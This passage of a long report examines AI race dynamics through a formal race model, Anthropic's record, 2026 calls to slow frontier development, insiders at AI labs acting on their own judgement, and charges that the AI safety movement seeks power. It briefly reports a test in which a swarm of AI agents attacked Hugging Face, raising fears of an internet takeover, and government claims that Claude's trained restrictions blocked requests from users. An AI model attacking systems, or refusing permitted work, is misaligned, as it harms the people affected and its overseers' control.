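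*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 working paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects caution. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. If the winner has taken care *s*, its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

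A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* (enmity) is how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins and all take full safety precautions. If *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

The teams' best choices depend on what they know:

- If no team knows any skill level, even its own, each takes care *μ*/(*ne*).
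- If each knows only its own skill, *x*, it takes care *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1).
- If all skill levels are public, the leading team takes care equal to its lead over the second team, divided by *e*. If it took any more, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

In each case, a result above 1 means full care. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

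| Teams | No skill levels known | Each team knows its own | All skill levels public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Extra teams usually raise the danger. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks, and the leader's advantage over the second team is usually smaller in a crowded field. Knowledge raises the danger in the table because a team that learns it is weak can win only by being reckless, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to hurry. But if skill matters much more (*μ* = 10) and each team knows only its own skill, a third team reduces the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent, because the best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two.

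In the model, enmity (*e*) represents the founders' distrust. A founder who joins the race because they believe a rival's victory would be terrible has a high *e*, and a team with a high *e* takes less care, so the belief that justifies joining also makes joining more dangerous. In the last case in the table, with five teams and public skill levels, halving every team's enmity reduces the risk from 45 percent to 27 percent.

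The model leaves out much of what Anthropic says it is trying to do. In the model, all the teams are equally good at safety, none can publish a method that makes the others' AI safer, and no government can set rules. It also ignores misuse, since it counts a safe AI as a success for the winner however the winner uses it. Anthropic could therefore accept the model and still argue that what rivals learn from Anthropic outweighs the pressure it puts on them. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that it does. He thinks Anthropic's example makes others race both to better safety practices and to superintelligence, and that even the best of those practices is woefully inadequate.

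### The record under commercial pressure

Anthropic's clearest early sacrifice was holding back its first model, Claude. It trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, so OpenAI reached the public first with ChatGPT that November. In March 2023, Anthropic said it had begun to release Claude because the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. Anthropic was still holding back from the frontier, but a year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' models. A critical forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders had led early investors and staff to expect it to keep holding back.

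Anthropic has also published research that other companies can use, including work on understanding what happens inside AI models, and detailed reports on the risks of its own systems. Mowshowitz writes that such reports from Anthropic and OpenAI often include embarrassing facts about the companies, which is a good sign because advertising would omit them. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law but actually follows another. In 2026 the company weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

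By September 2026, according to Karpf, Anthropic was winning the AI race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. This success fits Amodei's theory that a careful company has to succeed for others to copy it, but it would also fit a company that had gradually put money first.

Safe Superintelligence has no comparable record, because it planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Investors still valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, and they presumably expect a return. That November, Sutskever said on a podcast that he had come to place more value on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do. He may well be right, but gradual releases would expose the company to the product cycles it was founded to avoid.

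### Amodei asks for a slowdown

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but two developments changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. And in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

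He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The agreement between companies would need government support because competition law might forbid it. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

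Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. As The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports, he added that companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. He also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given concerns about safety. He may have given up very little, because OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a sale could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

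Musk wrote "Dario is right" and, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), repeated a suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release. He had once been a vocal critic of Anthropic, but International Business Times notes that the company had become a major customer for his data centres. Selling computing power to a rival is hard to reconcile with thinking that its victory would be a disaster, so either Musk had changed his mind about Anthropic or he was willing to set aside his distrust for the money. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat reported in September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

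These replies took little effort to write, but they are some evidence against the claim that rivals will never slow down. Stronger evidence comes from The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, which reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, though smaller-scale research continued. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. These measures were a real cost to a newly listed company, but Anthropic announced them too late to affect the price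 of the shares it had sold, unless it had already told investors.

Amodei also asked for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, although he said this could increase, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he wants for all companies, though he can fairly say that this is why he wants a law.

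Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They want shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The Free Press Journal reports that they also promise to publish OpenAI's progress on a measure they treat as close to a model's IQ. Regulators would need such figures to enforce any limit. But in the race model, rivals become less careful when they can see how close they are, unless some constraint binds all of them.

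Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to go further, and has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A founder who builds AI only because others would do it anyway should welcome such a ban if it could bind everyone. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant countries and companies. The November essay doesn't answer directly, but two of its reasons against a pause, the benefits of AI and Amodei's belief that it can be built safely, would apply even if every rival had stopped.

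## Insiders who acted on their own judgment (2019–2026)

Since 2019 a number of people inside AI companies have withheld a model, removed a chief executive, shared documents with outsiders, or resigned and warned the public. They give a rough real-world test of the unilateralist's curse. Five questions help to compare the cases:

1. How many people could have done it?
2. Could anyone undo it?
3. Whom did they consult?
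4. Did a legitimate channel exist?
5. Did they stand to gain?

### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It first released a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones over nine months, while outside researchers studied possible misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of preventing other scientists from checking its claims.

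OpenAI could publish the full GPT-2 model later, but nobody could take it back once it was out, and other groups could train something similar. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had made a copy and would release it. After talking to OpenAI's staff and other researchers he changed his mind, largely because he wanted developers to get used to being cautious before a truly dangerous model came along. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy, which took about $50,000 of computing to train. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

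After six months, another group made OpenAI's restraint pointless. The most optimistic group therefore decided for everyone, as the model of the curse predicts, though its optimism seems to have been justified.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which controlled the company, had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The independent directors were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

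On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman quit in protest. According to Fortune (2023), the board had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors.

Investors protested, and Microsoft, the largest of them, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. By Monday more than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back, and of the four who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

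The directors explained themselves more fully in testimony for the 2026 trial. Toner cited a pattern of behaviour, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley described repeated crises and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (Piedmont Exedra). She feared that the board was losing control just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Engadget, *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*).

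#### Four votes, but how many opinions?

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He then wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors, at their request, accusing Altman of consistently lying and setting executives against one another. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

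Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever hadn't checked her stories with several of the people they concerned, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested witnesses the directors might talk to, but didn't know whether anyone had. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

On paper, the removal was the opposite of a unilateralist situation. Altman and Brockman were certain to object, so the other four directors all had to agree, and any one of them could have stopped it. In the earlier model, one person deciding alone wrongly acts about one time in six, while four people who judge independently and must all agree wrongly act about once in 1,600. If all four adopt the same person's estimate, the risk goes back to one in six. The real case lies somewhere in between, because the directors relied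 heavily on Murati's evidence, but Toner and McCauley had also dealt with Altman themselves. Lopatto (2026) reports Toner's testimony that she was used to the board being poorly informed and had concluded that Altman wasn't motivated to help it oversee him.

#### What the directors stood to gain

The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, but some had other interests. In October, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported removing her. Brockman testified that he had also backed her removal, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. He had wanted D'Angelo removed or partially recused as well, because his company, Quora, had launched a competing chatbot. Dismissing Altman may therefore have looked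 like a way for Toner and D'Angelo to protect their seats.

Sutskever had a personal grievance, since he believed Altman was playing him off against Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded him as chief scientist. But he had a fortune in OpenAI shares, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial according to CTech, and Altman's removal put it at risk. He testified that he changed sides because the company would otherwise have been destroyed, and in his deposition he denied worrying about his shares. Saving the company also protected his shares, so we can't tell from his reversal which mattered more to him.

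That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed this and remembers Toner as the most supportive, though he didn't know which side had proposed it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Willingness to hand one's company to a rival is some evidence that someone cares more about safety than about their own position. The proposal also gave Altman's supporters a reason to suspect that the directors wanted to transfer control to people they agreed with.

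#### The case for Altman

Altman told the trial that he was honest and trustworthy, but his strongest defence is how the board treated him. After his return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

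WilmerHale also found that the decision didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is compatible with McCauley's testimony, because directors who can't trust a chief executive's reports can't oversee safety, even if they know of no unsafe product. But OODAloop (2024) noted that OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't examine WilmerHale's reasoning in detail. The two directors who supervised the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

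It is hard to tell how much the many signatures on the staff letter reflected support for Altman. Employees had expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his firing threatened the sale. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared everyone would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (Sarkari Forms). Meanwhile, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

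#### Authority without consultation

The removal is an awkward example because the directors followed one remedy for the curse and neglected another. They left the decision to a body with the legal right to make it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a non-profit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. But the directors didn't share their evidence with most of the people the removal would affect. According to 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever had discussed the removal with Murati "for a long time", so she knew far more than the rest of the staff.

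Altman's return within five days suggests that Sutskever was right to worry about how Altman would respond to a warning. But secrecy also kept Sutskever from sounding out employees. He had expected them not to feel strongly either way, and asking a few might have shown him otherwise. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of a charity's duties, but a drastic judgement to make on behalf of hundreds of employees who hadn't heard the evidence.

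Reversing the dismissal could not restore the directors' authority. Anyone who later considered removing Altman would know what had happened to the people who tried. In 2017, Sutskever had wanted an "ironclad" agreement to prevent one person from controlling AGI. He later said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of it will probably be very good at power, and that choosing that person will be like choosing between politicians.

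### A letter and a dismissal

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop suppressing criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted to be free to go public without punishment if these channels failed. OpenAI had created an anonymous hotline three months earlier, but it was little use to staff who were worried that the company wouldn't listen.

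One of the thirteen, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI let departing staff keep their shares after Kelsey Piper exposed the practice that May. Kokotajlo could not have known this when he refused, so his refusal is much better evidence of sincerity than Bankman-Fried's modest car.

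That April OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling superintelligence, for allegedly leaking information. By his account, he had taken a document about preparing for AGI, removed what he considered sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He had earlier given board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he said the company treated the memo as a major reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. He could not take the document back, but three readers couldn't do much with it. He later published widely read essays about AGI and started an investment fund, so he gained in the end, though he could hardly have counted on that.

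### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in May 2026 after almost three years at OpenAI. He resigned on 8 September, writing on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes his complaint that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but stay in the race because they think no rival will be as responsible. Coxon had moved there because he thought it was more open about safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* adds that he took his concerns to his bosses and considered a safety role, but concluded that even that role would make him complicit.

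Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his OpenAI shares (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Critics saw his exit as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the largest companies (Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*). Such rules might raise the value of his remaining shares, but the slowdown he wants would probably lower it. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Kokotajlo, one of those he met, told him he was right. Asking like-minded people after deciding is a weak check, though he had also spoken to managers who presumably disagreed.

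Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower because he revealed no secrets, and he told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. But he described an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that could help people justify pushing ahead. Ging-Jehli and colleagues found no exaggerated distrust in their experiments. One former employee's impression can't overturn that result, but they didn't study workplaces like his.

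The public is most likely to hear from the insider who is most worried. If 1,000 researchers judged the danger independently, with errors like those in the model of the curse, two-thirds of them would be within one unit of the truth, but the most alarmed would on average be about 3.2 units too pessimistic. This is a reason to discount a lone warning. Coxon's warning had some support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

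Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon's public warning didn't explain what anyone should do. The criticism is fair, but the omission also meant that Coxon left the choice to others. He later answered questions at a New York City Council hearing in October, where he called for a slowdown.

### Passing the decision on

One resignation rarely stops a project, but hundreds can, as OpenAI's directors discovered. Refusing to work is therefore something like a vote, because it usually works only if many people agree. Disclosing how a company behaves also lets more people judge, including people who may decide that nothing is wrong. Publishing a model or a method for building a weapon is different, because one reader is enough to cause harm. In the removal of Altman, four people kept the decision to themselves until everyone else forced them to share it.

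California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes it safer for insiders to report a danger and let others decide how to respond. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed.

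This weakens the excuse that there is nobody to tell, and it makes an insider's false alarms much less harmful. If an insider's alarms are right only 8 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, acting alone on one would usually be a mistake, but having an investigator check them would still be useful, since about one report in twelve would reveal a real emergency.

But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which may exclude someone who trains models, as Coxon did. It doesn't cover going to the press, and a general fear about superintelligence may not be specific enough to qualify. New York's council is considering a stronger incentive, a share of any penalties recovered from AI companies after a whistleblower's report, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York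 City Council AI hearing*. This would give insiders a selfish reason to report, but they would collect only if somebody else had established the violation.

### Which cases fit the curse

| Case | Who could act | Could anyone undo it? | Whom they consulted | Legitimate channel | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a copy of GPT-2 | Any group with the skill and about $50,000 | No | Leahy asked others and held back | No binding one | Recognition |
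| Removing Altman | Four directors together | The dismissal, but not the damage to the board | Murati, but not Altman, most staff or investors | The board itself | Board seats |
| "Right to Warn" | Any employee | Partly | One another and outside experts | A company hotline | Little |
| Aschenbrenner's document | Employees with similar knowledge | No, but it had few readers | The readers themselves | Managers and the board | Little at the time |
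| Coxon's resignation | Any researcher | Not the publicity | Managers, then friends | Managers | Fame |

The release of GPT-2 fits the model best, because one optimistic group could release it alone and nobody could reverse the result. The letter and Coxon's resignation don't fit, because neither could force a decision on anyone. Aschenbrenner's document comes slightly closer, because one person decided what outsiders could safely see. Altman's removal fits only in part. It needed four votes, but the four people who cast them shared much of their evidence and were choosing for a far larger group.

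None of these people tried to seize control of AI for themselves. The table includes only insiders whose actions became public, so it would leave out anyone who secretly copied a model, or who thought about acting alone and decided against it.

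## Charges that the AI safety movement wants control for itself (2023–2026)

While individual insiders acted on their own judgement, critics accused the whole AI safety movement of wanting control of AI for itself. They mean the researchers, campaigners, funders and companies, above all Anthropic, who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The critics include investors, academics, the head of the largest AI chip maker and the US Secretary of War. Most of them would benefit if people believed the charge, though it could still be true.

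### Rules that keep competitors out

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* applied an old account of US Prohibition to AI regulation. In that account, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely thought drink was evil, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling drink illegally. Andreessen's Baptists are people who believe AI could kill everyone, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government licensed a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He added that anyone who is paid a salary to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

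His best evidence came from three weeks earlier, in May, when Altman asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license the most powerful models. Altman also said he didn't want to slow down smaller companies, but even a rule that treats every company alike can do that. If complying costs $5 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million spends half.

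In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its heaviest requirements. He also said that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them.

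Both accusers had money at stake. Sacks came from a venture capital firm with investments in AI, and Andreessen's firm has helped fund a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws and has more than $100 million behind it. Anthropic has since given $20 million to a group on the other side.

The response to SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, is evidence against the charge. If safety rules mainly protected the largest companies, those companies should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it in 2024. Even after legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The companies' opposition makes a plot by the whole industry unlikely, but Anthropic alone could still prefer rules that burden it less than its rivals, as Karpf suspects.

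### An ideology of rule by an elite

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a broader charge in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from early twentieth-century eugenics and that their followers want to build AGI to create a utopia of their own design. In their view, talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity lets a small group gather power without answering to anyone.

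The movement's alleged descent from eugenics is partly real. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity, Bostrom included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than others. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent in the 1990s. Torres had also criticised him for discussing worldwide surveillance as protection against dangerous inventions.

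But an idea's origins are weak evidence of what people now want from it. Bengio and many other scientists came to fear AI without having been part of any of these movements. The bundle also groups people racing to build AGI with Yudkowsky, who wants governments to ban it.

Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the harms of large language models, and she says the company fired her. She now runs an institute that studies harms AI already causes, work that competes with research on catastrophe for attention and money. Torres is a former longtermist who broke with the movement. Gebru and Torres's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's history or motives, is that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but not one that is supposed to do everything, so the public has to take the word of the few companies that build it.

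### Paid advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Critics told Politico that the advisers were drawing lawmakers' attention towards human extinction and licensing rules that could help the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had ties to those companies. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

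Two months later Politico reported that the think tank RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to report on their most powerful models.

Horizon replied that its fellows worked for the offices that had chosen them and that it didn't tell the fellows what to recommend. Scientific societies have paid for similar fellowships since the 1970s. Politico also reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were funding AI advisers in Congress through one of these societies. Politico had no obvious stake, although opponents of regulation have made good use of its reporting.

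These replies show that the practice is normal, but it could still be harmful. A congressional office with no AI expert will depend heavily on the one it gets for free, and a single funder can shape the views of many offices by choosing whom to train. However, the influence proved easy to undo when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

### "Only they should do it"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Huang said Amodei believes that AI "is so scary that only they should do it". Amodei called this an outrageous lie in his interview with Kantrowitz the following month. He said he had never suggested that Anthropic should be the only company to build AI, and that he wanted other companies to copy its safety practices.

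The record supports Amodei. Anthropic's founding argument is that careful developers should be among the leaders, which is not a claim to a monopoly. Huang was also not neutral, because Amodei had been campaigning for tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China, which would cost Nvidia a large market. A month before Huang's remarks, Nvidia had mocked Anthropic for telling "tall tales" about smugglers who hid chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. That November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which suggests Huang did not seriously think the company wanted to put Nvidia's other customers out of business.

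Still, Amodei can't deny one version of the charge. He does want to stop authoritarian governments from building powerful AI, and export controls are a way to do that without their consent. He has argued for this openly and given reasons. But someone in China may not see much difference between "only we should build it" and "only democracies should build it."

### A veto over the military

The most serious accusation came from the US government. In July 2025, the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always forbidden using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI picks and attacks targets without a human decision. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".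 Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", barring it from defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on the 26th that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it what it asked for.

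On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He wrote that he would never let such a company "DICTATE HOW OUR GREAT MILITARY FIGHTS AND WINS WARS". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. He wrote that its true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He added that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

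The department's best evidence is Under Secretary Emil Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. In his account, Anthropic's leaders said that officials wanting an exception to one of the limits would have to call the company in real time. If a commander needed an exception in the middle of an attack, that requirement would look a lot like a veto. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) adds that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude have more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

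Anthropic had an answer to each point. Its offer to take calls was an offer to relax its limits, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to the operation. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The two limits were only written terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the department was using Claude, and it couldn't alter the model or shut it down once the department had it. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

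The last offer matters most because Anthropic could only decline to help with something, not stop it from happening as a veto would. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Hegseth's remark about his many other suppliers therefore undermines his charge. The charge would carry more weight if one company were so far ahead that the military had no real alternative. The government remained interested in Anthropic's later model Mythos after the ban, which suggests that this is plausible. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, put the case more carefully than Hegseth. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

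The department's conduct makes it hard to believe that it feared sabotage. It threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before declaring it a danger. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed:

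| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The procedural steps the department skipped | A serious error | A harmless error |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

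Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The California court's permanent injunction remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, but the department can still exclude Anthropic under the other law. The dissenting judge in Washington thought this law also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

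On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Each side now accuses the other of escaping the usual checks. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that announcing a decision first and justifying it afterwards is "the hallmark of pretext" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). The court had not ruled by 20 November (Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*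 in Lawfare (2026)).

According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. judges said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They did not find that Anthropic wanted power.

### Power-seeking without bad motives

Richard Ngo, the researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, had already argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) that motives matter less than the movement supposes.

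His opening claim is that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", by which he means that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. This doesn't imply that its members are selfish, or even that they're making a mistake, since nobody gets much done without some power. His examples are raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to shape the values of AI systems, giving jobs and grants to people who share the concern, keeping research and models secret, and recruiting students. He thinks the community does more of this than most other advocacy groups, for three reasons:

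- It cares unusually strongly about results, and power helps to get almost any result.
- It feels an unusual urgency and responsibility. Many members think the rest of the world will act too late and that somebody needs a central plan.
- It concentrates on elites whose members have similar motives. This is partly because it's young and its subject is abstract, and partly because its founders were like that.

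Ngo next claims that the world defends itself against people who seem to be gathering power. Outsiders can't easily check a stated motive, especially when ambition would lead to the same actions, so they look at who ends up with more power. He considers this sensible because people who seek power often invent good reasons for it afterwards. His examples of these defences include criticism of companies that withhold their models, attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism, questions about whose values an AI will follow, and the rise of a movement for open-source AI. Most of the charges above would fit on his list.

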